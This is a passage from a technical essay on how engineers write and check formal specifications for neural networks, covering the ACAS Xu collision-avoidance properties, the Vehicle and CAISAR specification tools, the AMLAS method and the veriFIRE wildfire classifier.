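Katz and colleagues required property 3 of all but three of the 45 networks. The three exceptions are for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They probably left these out because two aircraft due to meet within a second will pass each other at different heights, long before they lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" is good advice.

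VNN-COMP dropped this exception. When MathWorks followed the competition and tested property 3 on all 45 networks, the property failed on exactly those three. The tutorial for Vehicle, a specification language, uses one of these networks as its example and prints a counterexample. (The intruder's heading in the counterexample is 3.099997, just below the property's minimum of 3.10, probably because of rounding, so strictly the property doesn't cover it.) Someone who saw only the word "violated" would not guess that the network was probably right. Experts know which networks a property applies to, but this information is easily lost when other people copy the formula.

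### Whether the argument holds

The claim that no complete specification exists to copy is convincing for a pedestrian detector, but it isn't true of ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu table already gives advice for every state it contains, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* shows how to verify that the networks reproduce it. Devanbu and colleagues note that many networks have predecessors in ordinary software, which testers can use as an approximate reference.

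Agreement with the table is also an incomplete requirement. The table covers only separate points, and MathWorks warns that poor interpolation between them can cause collisions. According to Katz and colleagues, a network can sometimes do better than the table because its output varies continuously. Under a requirement to match the table, such improvements would count as errors. The optimisation that produced the table also weighed collision risk against the number of unnecessary alerts, and comparing a network with the table cannot show whether the designers got that balance right.

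The claim about inherited errors is better supported. Property 8 failed because, for at least one input, the network's advice was neither "clear of conflict" nor weak left. Anyone who had inferred rules from this network's behaviour might have recorded the mistake as a rule. Simulations had already revealed the same fault, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining would address it. But they recognised it as a fault because the network's advice differed from the table, so the independent source here was a file rather than an expert.

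Experts also make mistakes when they state properties. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks it was meant for, and Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. Recognising this took knowledge of the system, which supports involving experts. But the experts' first statement of the property was wrong for nearly every network, and the verifier's counterexamples exposed the error. An engineer in a hurry to certify a system could similarly judge a real fault acceptable. Property 2 remains in VNN-COMP, and MathWorks found violations on 39 of the 45 networks.

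Good evidence supports the claim that how serious an error is depends on what the system is used for. Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness around five arbitrary points, and at two of them the advice changed within a radius of 0.05. On the scale the networks use, that radius allows the distance to change by about 3,000 feet and each angle by 18 degrees. The test does not show whether the advice changes in a dangerous place. The robustness formula treats an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance, the same as a missing turn, which can be fatal. The researchers concluded that someone would have to set an acceptable radius for each point separately.

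So verifiers need partial properties from a source that is independent of the network and has information about its use. For ACAS Xu in 2017, that source was mostly the people who had designed the system. But the source need not be a person, since the table served for property 8, and a physical law, a regulation or a program that can interpret engineering documents might also serve. One could still reasonably argue that a person should decide which errors are tolerable, because a person will have to answer for the result. That is an argument about responsibility, and the three claims do not establish its conclusion.

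### What the solver needs to see

Even an expert who knows the right property may not be able to write it in a form that a verifier accepts. VNN-LIB, the standard format, does not let users define a term once and reuse it, and its first version could not treat an image as a single object, so each pixel needed its own lines. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which the one-line definition of local robustness becomes a file of a couple of thousand lines.

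With only five inputs, ACAS Xu gives much shorter files, but they are still hard to read. This is property 3 in the style of VNN-LIB, without the lines that declare the variables. The numbers come from CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, rounded to four decimal places:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035))   (assert (<= X_0 -0.2986))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.0095))   (assert (<= X_1  0.0095))
(assert (>= X_2  0.4934))   (assert (<= X_2  0.5))
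(assert (>= X_3  0.3))      (assert (<= X_3  0.5))
(assert (>= X_4  0.3))      (assert (<= X_4  0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))       (assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))       (assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The first five rows give the input ranges. The last two make "clear of conflict" (Y_0) the lowest score, which is the violation that the verifier looks for. Networks train better on inputs of similar size, so engineers subtract an average from each input and divide by the width of its range, which is why the values are not in feet or radians. The ownship's minimum speed of 980 feet per second becomes (980 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.3, and the intruder's minimum of 960 feet per second also becomes (960 − 600) / 1,200 = 0.3.

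Daggitt and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *embedding gap*. A program converts a meaningful input x into the network's numbers with a function e, applies the network f, and converts the result back with a function u. The expert states a property of u(f(e(x))), but the verifier checks a property of f alone, and engineers have lacked a practical way to prove that one implies the other. The gap is easier to handle when e only rescales the input than when it encodes categories as numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. To save time, people usually let the verifier search all values between 0 and 1, so it may return a counterexample at 0.97, which has no meaning in the application.

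The scale of the network's inputs can affect what the experts write. Property 1 applies to intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away, an odd threshold for an aviation engineer to choose. On the network's scale, that distance is exactly 0.6, and the limits on the two speeds are 0.45 and −0.45. Someone probably picked round numbers on that scale and then converted them into physical units.

### Languages closer to the application

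Vehicle is one answer to the embedding gap. The user defines the rescaling once, as part of the specification, and writes everything else in ordinary units. A compiler then produces the verifier's queries and translates any counterexample back. This is a condensed version of property 3 from the tutorial, with some of the names changed:

```
aheadAndClosing x =
  1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! angle <= 0.06 and
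  x ! heading >= 3.10 and
  x ! ownSpeed >= 980 and
  x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

property3 = forall x . validInput x and aheadAndClosing x =>
  not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)
```

The exclamation mark selects one of the five inputs, and the double arrow means "implies". Daggitt and colleagues expect that experts who know nothing about machine learning will be able to read and check specifications like this one.

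An error in the tutorial supports this view. Its comments give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, but the original uses feet. An aviation engineer would quickly notice that 980 metres per second is nearly three times the speed of sound, while nobody would notice anything strange about 0.3.

Other errors are harder to see. The tutorial divides the ownship's speed by 1,200 instead of 1,100, apparently because it treats the range as starting at 0 instead of 100. The limit of 980 feet per second then becomes 0.275, which corresponds to about 950 on the network's scale. The tutorial and CAISAR's manual also treat ties differently. If "clear of conflict" shares the lowest score with another advisory, the network passes the tutorial's version of property 3 but fails the manual's. Vehicle's compiler rejects a reference to a sixth input when there are only five, but this kind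 of check does not detect a wrong unit or divisor.

Vehicle can also reduce copying. Engineers may need the same property to train a network, to verify it, and to prove something about the system around it. Daggitt and colleagues say that engineers usually write the property three times and judge informally that the versions agree. Their compiler generates all three versions from one specification. They have used Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the training and verification versions match, but they have not yet formalised the translation for proofs about the wider system.

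CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, closes the gap in another way. It adds the rescaling to the network as extra layers, so that the verifier works on inputs in feet and radians. It can pass one specification to nine verification tools. Alberti and colleagues measured the cost by running each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, in rescaled numbers and in original units:

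| Verifier | Rescaled numbers | Original units |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proofs, 4 timeouts | 2 proofs, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proofs, 2 counterexamples | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| Marabou | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 crashes |
| maraboupy (Marabou's Python version) | 6 proofs, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

Marabou crashed because it does not support an operation that the extra layers need. The results for maraboupy are more worrying because all four counterexamples it reported in original units are for properties that hold. An engineer could show that these counterexamples are false by running the network on the reported inputs or by using a second verifier, which CAISAR makes easy. But for now, writing a property in the expert's units can prevent a verifier from proving it.

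Both languages also depend on VNN-LIB, the format underneath them. Roy and colleagues found that version 1.0 never defined a grammar and that verifiers had come to accept incompatible variants. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, defines the grammar and the exact mathematical question that each file encodes, and its designers have formalised these definitions in Agda. Developers of a language like Vehicle can now try to prove that their translation into VNN-LIB is correct.

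The network itself still has no formally defined meaning, because VNN-LIB relies on ONNX, a common file format for networks that has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what any network format must define and leaving the details to each version of ONNX. A working group has been preparing a semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

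Verification tools cannot directly check some properties, however clearly an expert writes them. Vehicle can only pass linear conditions to Marabou, and neither Vehicle nor CAISAR directly supports statements of the form "for every encounter there is some turn that avoids a collision". Suppose an engineer wanted property 3 to apply from ten seconds before a collision, instead of at a fixed distance. The precondition would need the aircraft's closing speed, which involves the product of a speed and the cosine of an angle. This product is not linear, so the engineer would have to approximate the precondition with many small boxes.

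Vision and language are even harder, and Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle does not easily apply to them. An expert can write a limit on the distance to an intruder because that distance is one of the network's inputs, but a network that takes a photograph as input receives only pixel values, none of which is the distance to a pedestrian.

A property may also be stated in familiar units and still be hard to judge. Daggitt and colleagues verify a controller that uses the current and previous readings of a car's position to keep it on a road in a gusty crosswind. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. A driver can read every number in this rule and still not know whether it keeps the car on the road. To establish that it does, the researchers needed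 a proof about how the car moves.

The Vehicle tutorial ends with an exercise, which it rates as hard, on a network trained on a well-known data set of iris flowers. Readers have to study the data and write a few "obvious properties" that the network should have, and the tutorial suggests Wikipedia for those who don't know much about irises.

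## How engineers find out what to check: the wildfire detector

An encyclopedia article may be enough for writing properties about irises, but for a system that could kill people, engineers usually start by identifying a hazard. They decide what the whole system must do to keep that hazard acceptably rare, work out what this requires of the network, and write that requirement as a formula that a verifier accepts.

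### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers most of this route. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a network that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car.

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Safety engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles, which gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the car has several chances to notice it, and the engineers work out how many of those frames the network must get right. They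 also work out how far away the network must be able to detect a sign, based on the car's top speed and how well it brakes on a bad road. The resulting requirement is to detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres.

Paterson and colleagues add two requirements. The chance of reporting a stop sign that doesn't exist must stay below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. The reported position must also be within 1.2 metres of the true one, because a car that misplaces a sign may respond to one meant for other traffic.

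None of these three requirements is written in terms of neural networks, so in the next stage Paterson and colleagues replace them with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. Somebody then has to show that 0.90 is high enough, which includes converting metres on the road into overlap between boxes in a picture. The network must also keep this score in rain, fog, glare and unusual light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. Domain experts help to set the range for each condition. The example has three or four levels for each of six conditions, which makes 1,728 combinations.

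| Step | Stop-sign example | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed | Safety engineers |
| Requirement on the component | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Safety engineers, in discussion with machine-learning developers |
| Requirement on the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions | Developers, with domain experts setting the ranges |
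| Check of the translation | The network requirement delivers what the system needs | Domain experts, by review, or engineers running a simulation |
| Formula for a verifier | None | – |

The last row is empty because the example ends with a score, mean average precision. This score is an average over a set of pictures, so it doesn't fit the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". A detector could reach 0.90 on a large test set and still miss one particular sign in every frame. To use a verifier, someone has to find a requirement that matters to the system and can be written as a statement about every input in a range.

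AMLAS also takes the hazard analysis as given. Its safety argument includes the assumption that earlier work identified the right requirements for the component, so any hazard the safety engineers overlooked will be missing from every later step. Researchers at York also regard the translation as an unsolved problem. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) count specifying traceable requirements among the field's most significant challenges.

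### The remaining life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put a third version of its AI guidance out for consultation and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed both as proposals.

The agency has already tried formal verification with Collins Aerospace, on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimates. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the project's 2023 report, concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended, all of which relate to certification objectives in the previous version of the guidance. It also concludes that the tools need further development to handle larger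 problems.

Ladner and colleagues report that the robustness properties for the remaining-life networks Collins contributed to VNN-COMP change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range. These are probably the closest to what a maintenance engineer would say about a bearing, and a script that perturbs test data can't supply that range.

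Even monotonicity needed some interpretation. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to the sequence of values one indicator of the equipment's condition takes during a time window, not to the effect of raising a single number. The verification specialists did not work alone, since they thank two people for feedback on the estimator and for data on how bearings degrade.

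Kirov and colleagues started with properties that should hold for all inputs. To use existing tools efficiently, they verified local versions around the points of the test dataset, and left the question of how good this approximation is to future work. The wildfire detector's engineers made a similar compromise and have published more about how they arrived at their properties.

### What the clients wanted

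The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Israeli company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concerns an airborne system that looks for wildfires with infrared sensors and two neural networks. A search network scans the images and crops a small area around each suspicious spot. A classifier then receives each crop as a pair of frames, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and gives it a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert. The project has so far verified only the classifier.

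The system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a fire. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022), in *veriFIRE*, consider a missed fire more dangerous. Ideally they would have proved that the classifier recognises every possible wildfire in every possible image, but this property is hard to state rigorously because nobody can define a wildfire in pixels, and the same is true of a pedestrian.

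Most verification tools at the time concentrated on local robustness, which Amir and colleagues found was "of limited interest to potential clients". They don't give the clients' reasons, but one is probably that a wildfire detector has to respond to small changes. An early-stage wildfire fills less than a pixel of the sensor's view and is only slightly brighter than its surroundings, so a crop with a fire differs from one without by a small change to a few pixels. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would miss these fires.

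The clients wanted a different assurance: if the system detects a weak fire in some scene, it must also detect a stronger fire there. Amir and colleagues turned this into a property called *local consistency*. For a background b and a fire pattern t, it requires that

> for all α₁ ≥ α₂: f(b + α₁ · t) ≥ f(b + α₂ · t).

Here f is the classifier and α is the intensity of the fire. The property is a kind of monotonicity in the strength of a pattern spread over several pixels, rather than in a single input. It fits the clients' demand well because, if a stronger fire never scores lower than a weaker one, the stronger fire passes every threshold that the weaker one passes. This matters because Elbit sets the threshold separately for its clients' needs, after a short evaluation period in which it balances false alarms against missed fires.

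*Global consistency* requires the same for every fire pattern and every background. Either set may be infinite, and Amir and colleagues expected this version to be much harder to prove.

The formula also depends on the assumption that a fire can be represented by adding numbers to an image. Elbit had already made this assumption for training, where its simulator adds an artificial fire signal to infrared recordings of landscapes without fires. Its clients accept this practice. Amir and colleagues consider simple addition a good approximation while a fire is still smaller than a pixel. It would presumably be a poor one for a large fire that hides part of the landscape, but the system is meant to raise the alarm well before a fire grows that large.

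### The version that the verifier checked

The 2022 paper contained definitions but no verification results. Those came in June 2026, when Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, reported on a narrower version of the property:

> for all α from 1 to 2: f(b + α · t) ≥ f(b + t).

It compares each intensity with the baseline of 1 rather than comparing every pair of intensities, and it stops at twice the baseline. The fire appears only in the current frame, and the earlier frame is unchanged.

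This property is weaker than full monotonicity. Suppose a fire scores 0.60 at intensity 1, 0.90 at intensity 1.5 and 0.70 at intensity 2. If no other score falls below 0.60, the classifier passes, because the property only compares each score with the one at intensity 1. But with a threshold of 0.80, the system would detect the fire at 1.5 and miss it at 2, which the clients wanted to rule out. The narrower property still guarantees that if the system detects the fire at intensity 1, it will also detect the fire at every intensity up to 2.

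In another respect, the property is stricter than the clients' demand. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.94 as the fire grows, the classifier violates the property, although the system would raise an alert at both scores. The property allows no tolerance, so even a drop in the sixth decimal place is a violation.

Refaeli and colleagues don't explain why they fixed one side of the comparison, but doing so simplifies the query. Engineers can run the classifier once at intensity 1 and treat its score as a constant, instead of giving the verifier two copies of the network.

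### Adding a layer

The verifier still needs a defined set of inputs to check. Each crop has 25 by 25 pixels in two frames, or 1,250 numbers. Giving every pixel its own range would be a mistake, because the set would then include pictures in which one pixel of the fire brightens while its neighbour fades. No change in the fire's intensity produces such a picture, so a counterexample of this kind would be irrelevant to the property.

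Refaeli and colleagues solved this by adding a layer in front of the classifier. The new layer has a single input s, the intensity, and it produces the whole crop:

> L(s) = b + s · t.

This formula already has the form of a network layer, with the fire pattern as the weights and the background as the constants. For a crop with three pixels, the background might be (10, 12, 11) and the fire pattern (0, 4, 1). At s = 1 the layer outputs (10, 16, 12), and at s = 2 it outputs (10, 20, 13). The fire doesn't reach the first pixel, so its weight is zero and its value never changes. All weights for the earlier frame are zero for the same reason.

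The verifier receives the layer and the classifier as one network with one input and one output. If the baseline score is 0.83, the query needs only three lines besides the declarations. In the style of VNN-LIB they would be:

```
(assert (>= X_0 1))
(assert (<= X_0 2))
(assert (<  Y_0 0.83))
```

The last line is the violation. The technique resembles the layers CAISAR adds to convert units, but the wildfire layer also excludes impossible pictures, because every crop it can produce shows the same fire at some intensity.

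Each query covers one background and one fire pattern, so Refaeli and colleagues built a separate network for each of 2,011 pairs. They needed no further expert input because, once the engineers had decided what a stronger fire meant, a program could produce the rest from Elbit's recordings and simulator.

### The blur property and the sources of its numbers

Another property Elbit needs is that the classifier detects a fire through any sensor of the same model. The sensor's optics spread the light of a tiny, distant fire over neighbouring pixels, and small differences in manufacture make some sensors blur more than others, so the same fire can look different through two of them.

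Refaeli and colleagues describe each case with four numbers. Two of them, x and y, locate the fire within the central pixel, σ measures how far the sensor spreads the light, and I is the fire's intensity. A function ψ turns x, y and σ into a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which the engineers multiply by I and add to the current frame. If E stands for adding the patch to a given background, the property is

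> for all x, y, σ and I in their ranges: f(E(I · ψ(x, y, σ))) ≥ τ,

where τ is the alert threshold. To fill in this formula, the engineers needed information from several sources:

| What the formula needs | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The blur function ψ | The sensor's manufacturer, which modelled the optics and checked the model in a laboratory |
| The range of σ | Variation between manufactured sensors; the exact limits are confidential |
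| x and y between −0.5 and 0.5 | Geometry, since the fire lies somewhere within the central pixel |
| The acceptable rate of false alarms | The system's operational requirements |
| The threshold τ | The classifier's scores on flight recordings without fires, combined with that rate |
| The lowest intensity I₀ | Randomised trials to find a weak fire that the classifier still detects |
| The highest intensity I₁ | Limits of the sensor and its manufacture |
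| The backgrounds | Infrared recordings from flights |

No single expert could have filled in this table, because the manufacturer knew the optics, the false-alarm rate depends on what clients will tolerate, and Elbit had the recordings. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Elbit, and the academics include Guy Katz, first author on *Reluplex*. So, as before, verification specialists wrote the properties together with engineers who knew the product.

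I₀ comes from trials of the classifier itself, so the property requires the classifier to detect fires of a strength that it had already detected in tests. This check is useful for finding exceptions, but it can't reveal that the classifier is too insensitive overall, because a less sensitive classifier would get a higher I₀ and might pass just as easily. Someone who knows how small a fire must be for a crew to put it out in time could provide an independent limit, but neither veriFIRE paper mentions asking firefighters.

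The blur property was harder to encode than the intensity property because the manufacturer's blur function is a nonlinear simulation containing operations that current verifiers don't support. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained another network to imitate the function, using patches it computed from sampled values of the four numbers. This blur network has 18,521 parameters, compared with 92,481 for the classifier. A fixed layer adds its patch to the background, and the verifier receives the blur network, this layer and the classifier as a single network with four inputs.

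### What the verifier found

The team used the α,β-CROWN verifier to check both properties. They ran each intensity query on one CPU and each blur query on a GPU, with a four-hour limit for blur.

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexamples | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timeouts | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Total | 2,011 | 2,011 |
| Mean time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
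| Mean time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of blur queries. The description of the experiment gives 1,698, one for each background in a subset of the collection. The results section gives 2,011, which is the sum of the three outcomes.

The average time for blur queries also needs correcting. Refaeli and colleagues report 2,188 seconds (about 36 minutes) over all queries, a figure that results only if each timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as the four hours it took raises the average to about 11,100 seconds (just over three hours) and the total to more than 6,200 hours of graphics-processor time. All the intensity queries together took about 126 processor hours.

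Blur queries are harder partly because the verifier must search over four numbers instead of one. When only the intensity varies, an engineer could also test thousands of values for each crop and would probably find most of the violations. The proofs are most useful for the 1,134 crops where such testing would find nothing, because they rule out a narrow dip in the score between two tested intensities.

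Some of the 877 counterexamples may be harmless. Each one means only that the score fell below its baseline at some higher intensity. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how far the scores fell, or how often a fire detected at intensity 1 dropped below the alert threshold. These details matter because the classifier's clients want certainty and Refaeli and colleagues write that the networks are already in operational use, though elsewhere in the paper they write that Elbit is still considering the system for aircraft.

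Engineers could use the same encoding to answer the clients' question more directly. They could keep only the crops in which the classifier detects the fire at intensity 1, and require every score up to intensity 2 to stay above τ instead of above the baseline. Every counterexample would then be a fire that the classifier detects at intensity 1 but misses at a higher intensity.

The 212 blur counterexamples are fewer but more serious, because in each one the system would miss a fire of operational strength. An engineer can easily confirm them by putting the four numbers into the manufacturer's function and running the classifier on the result. The 1,251 timeouts are harder to interpret. The verifier found its counterexamples in 44 seconds on average, so the property may well hold for the crops still undecided after four hours but be difficult to prove. Those crops may also contain violations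 that are hard to find.

### Fires and errors outside the proofs

Each proof applies to one recorded background, so it doesn't cover a landscape that Elbit's aircraft haven't filmed, or even the next frame of the same flight. Global consistency, which would cover all backgrounds, remains unproved, and the counterexamples refute it for this classifier if it includes these crops and fire patterns. It is now more useful to ask how common the violations are, and the 44% helps estimate that only to the extent that the 2,011 crops resemble what the aircraft will see.

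The proofs also assume that the search network has cropped the image around any fire. If it hasn't, the classifier never receives the fire and the system raises no alarm. The queries also don't cover the separate program that prepares the images when a fire is already faintly visible in the earlier frame.

Neither property covers false alarms. A classifier that gave every crop the highest score would pass all 4,022 queries, since its score would never fall and would always be above the threshold. Only the trials on recordings without fires would expose it. The formulas address one of the two hazards the project began with, and statistical testing has to deal with false alarms.

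The blur proofs have another gap, because they cover the network that imitates the blur function rather than the function itself. Refaeli and colleagues compared the two on a validation set and found an error below the sensor's noise. That is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a larger error between the sampled points. Even a small error could matter where the score is barely above the threshold. The team plans to verify the blur network in future work.

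If someone could prove that no pixel of the patch is ever wrong by more than some amount e, the engineers could include the error in the property:

> for all p in the ranges, and all d with no entry larger than e in size: f(E(B(p) + d)) ≥ τ.

Here p is the four numbers, B is the blur network and d is a separate error for each of the 25 pixels. The clients had little interest in robustness to small changes in pixels, but a complete proof of the blur property would probably need it. Checking this robustness would also add 25 inputs to the queries, most of which already time out.

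### From counterexamples to retraining

Refaeli and colleagues don't expect verification to become part of Elbit's standard development process yet, partly because industrial networks are often larger than this one. For now, the counterexamples are mainly useful for improving the classifier. Engineers examine them for the background textures or fire patterns that cause the failures, then add more examples of that kind to the training data and retrain. In AMLAS, developers likewise use the conditions under which a network fails verification to decide what data to collect or which requirements to reconsider. The veriFIRE team has not yet published results for a retrained classifier, so it is unclear how many violations retraining removes.

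When a query times out, the team adjusts the verifier's settings or the ranges in the property. Changing the settings is harmless, but narrowing a range changes what the proof covers. If a query succeeds only after the team lowers the upper limit of σ, someone who knows the sensors has to confirm that none in service blurs more than the new limit.

Retraining would also require the engineers to determine τ and I₀ again, because both come from the old classifier's scores. They would then have to repeat all the queries, because a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones.

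## The view that network properties should be derived from system requirements

The wildfire engineers used their judgement to turn what their clients wanted into a formula. To connect the two more tightly, some researchers would write an exact requirement for the whole system, then calculate or prove what the network must do for the system to meet it.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue for starting with the requirements of the whole machine because the network's own task, such as recognising pedestrians, often has no formal definition. But a car needs a pedestrian detector only to avoid hitting people, and the requirement "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to write exactly. They think the learned component may not need a formal specification, and that an approximate one, inferred from its behaviour, could be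 enough for testing it.

This approach also lets experts work in familiar quantities, such as a car's stopping distance, even when the network receives only pixels.

### The emergency brake

In their 2018 survey of properties, Seshia and colleagues write the requirement for an automatic emergency brake as

> G [moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ].

The G means "at every moment" and comes from signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Whenever the car is moving, its distance from any object must be greater than Δ. The network doesn't appear in the formula, and its labels matter only through their effect on that distance.

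A verifier that checks only the network can't use this formula directly, because the distance also depends on the controller, the brakes, the road and the object over an entire journey. To verify each part separately, engineers would need requirements that together guarantee the distance, and the network's requirement again seems to need the missing definition of a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues accept this difficulty. They can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

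*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) shows how such guidance works. A simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the brake depends on a camera and an image classifier. The researchers simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Improving the network won't help in cases where the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, and the network's mistakes are harmless where the car stops safely even with the one that is always wrong. The network matters only for the remaining combinations of speed and distance, so the researchers look for misclassified pictures there.

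They generated pictures of a desert road, varying the other vehicle's position and the brightness. The classifier AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. At 25 miles per hour in the simulation, such a miss caused a crash from 40 metres but was harmless from 45 metres. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the brake uses radar at that range. A robustness property would treat all three mistakes alike.

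The method can find crashes, but Dreossi and colleagues don't expect it to prove that such a complex system is safe. It also needs someone to choose what to vary, in this case position and brightness, and a user to define by hand how a position in the picture corresponds to a distance on the road.

The braking formula needs further assumptions. If a child runs out from behind a parked van at a distance smaller than Δ, a moving car violates the formula whatever its software does. Seshia and colleagues propose identifying assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient for safety and monitoring whether they hold while the car drives. Someone has to decide whether those assumptions are reasonable for the roads the car will use.

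### Collisions between aircraft that follow the advice

The ACAS Xu networks provide good evidence that properties of a network alone can fail to address whether the whole system is safe. Each of their original properties concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead examined whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice avoids a collision.

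The assumptions make the problem easy for the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, outside the system's operating range. A collision occurs if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

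Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cells, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same height throughout.
2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
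4. They repeated this second by second until no earlier states remained, which proves the cell safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete path to a collision.

Rounding leaves a finite number of states to check, so the method only has to run the networks, without analysing their layers. But any proof then applies to a system that rounds its inputs, and a collision may result from the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the collision paths on the original system and found real collisions, usually in less than a minute.

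In one case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system issues an advisory to turn back into it. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

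When the aircraft fly at the same height, the system uses only five of its 45 networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that all five satisfy properties 3 and 4, which forbid a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is close ahead. Bak and Tran later found collisions between aircraft flying at the same height, so those proofs, though correct, don't establish that the aircraft stay apart.

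The safety proof succeeded for part of the operating range. The rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Proving this took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system has a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

Such collisions are rare in random tests. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The ownship flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of these collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran sampled speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range, so the rate isn't an estimate for real air traffic.

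Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, found 8 collisions per million encounters when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 per million when it turned steadily. No system can meet the requirement "never collide", because an intruder that is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it will catch it whatever advice the system gives. Someone who knows air traffic therefore has to say which manoeuvres the system must cope with.

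Sheikhi and Bak thought in 2023 that the available tools could not verify the original system over its full operating range. The networks are also compressed versions of an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. The benchmark has hardly changed, though. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition still used the ten original properties, in 186 queries, none of which involves the aircraft's motion.

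### From a limit in the blood to a property of the network

A network property can guarantee the safety of a whole system if someone derives it for that purpose. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) derives such a property for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The system requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit L, however long the treatment lasts.

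The derivation starts with a model of the body as a single container. If a patient swallows a dose D, its contribution to the concentration after t hours is

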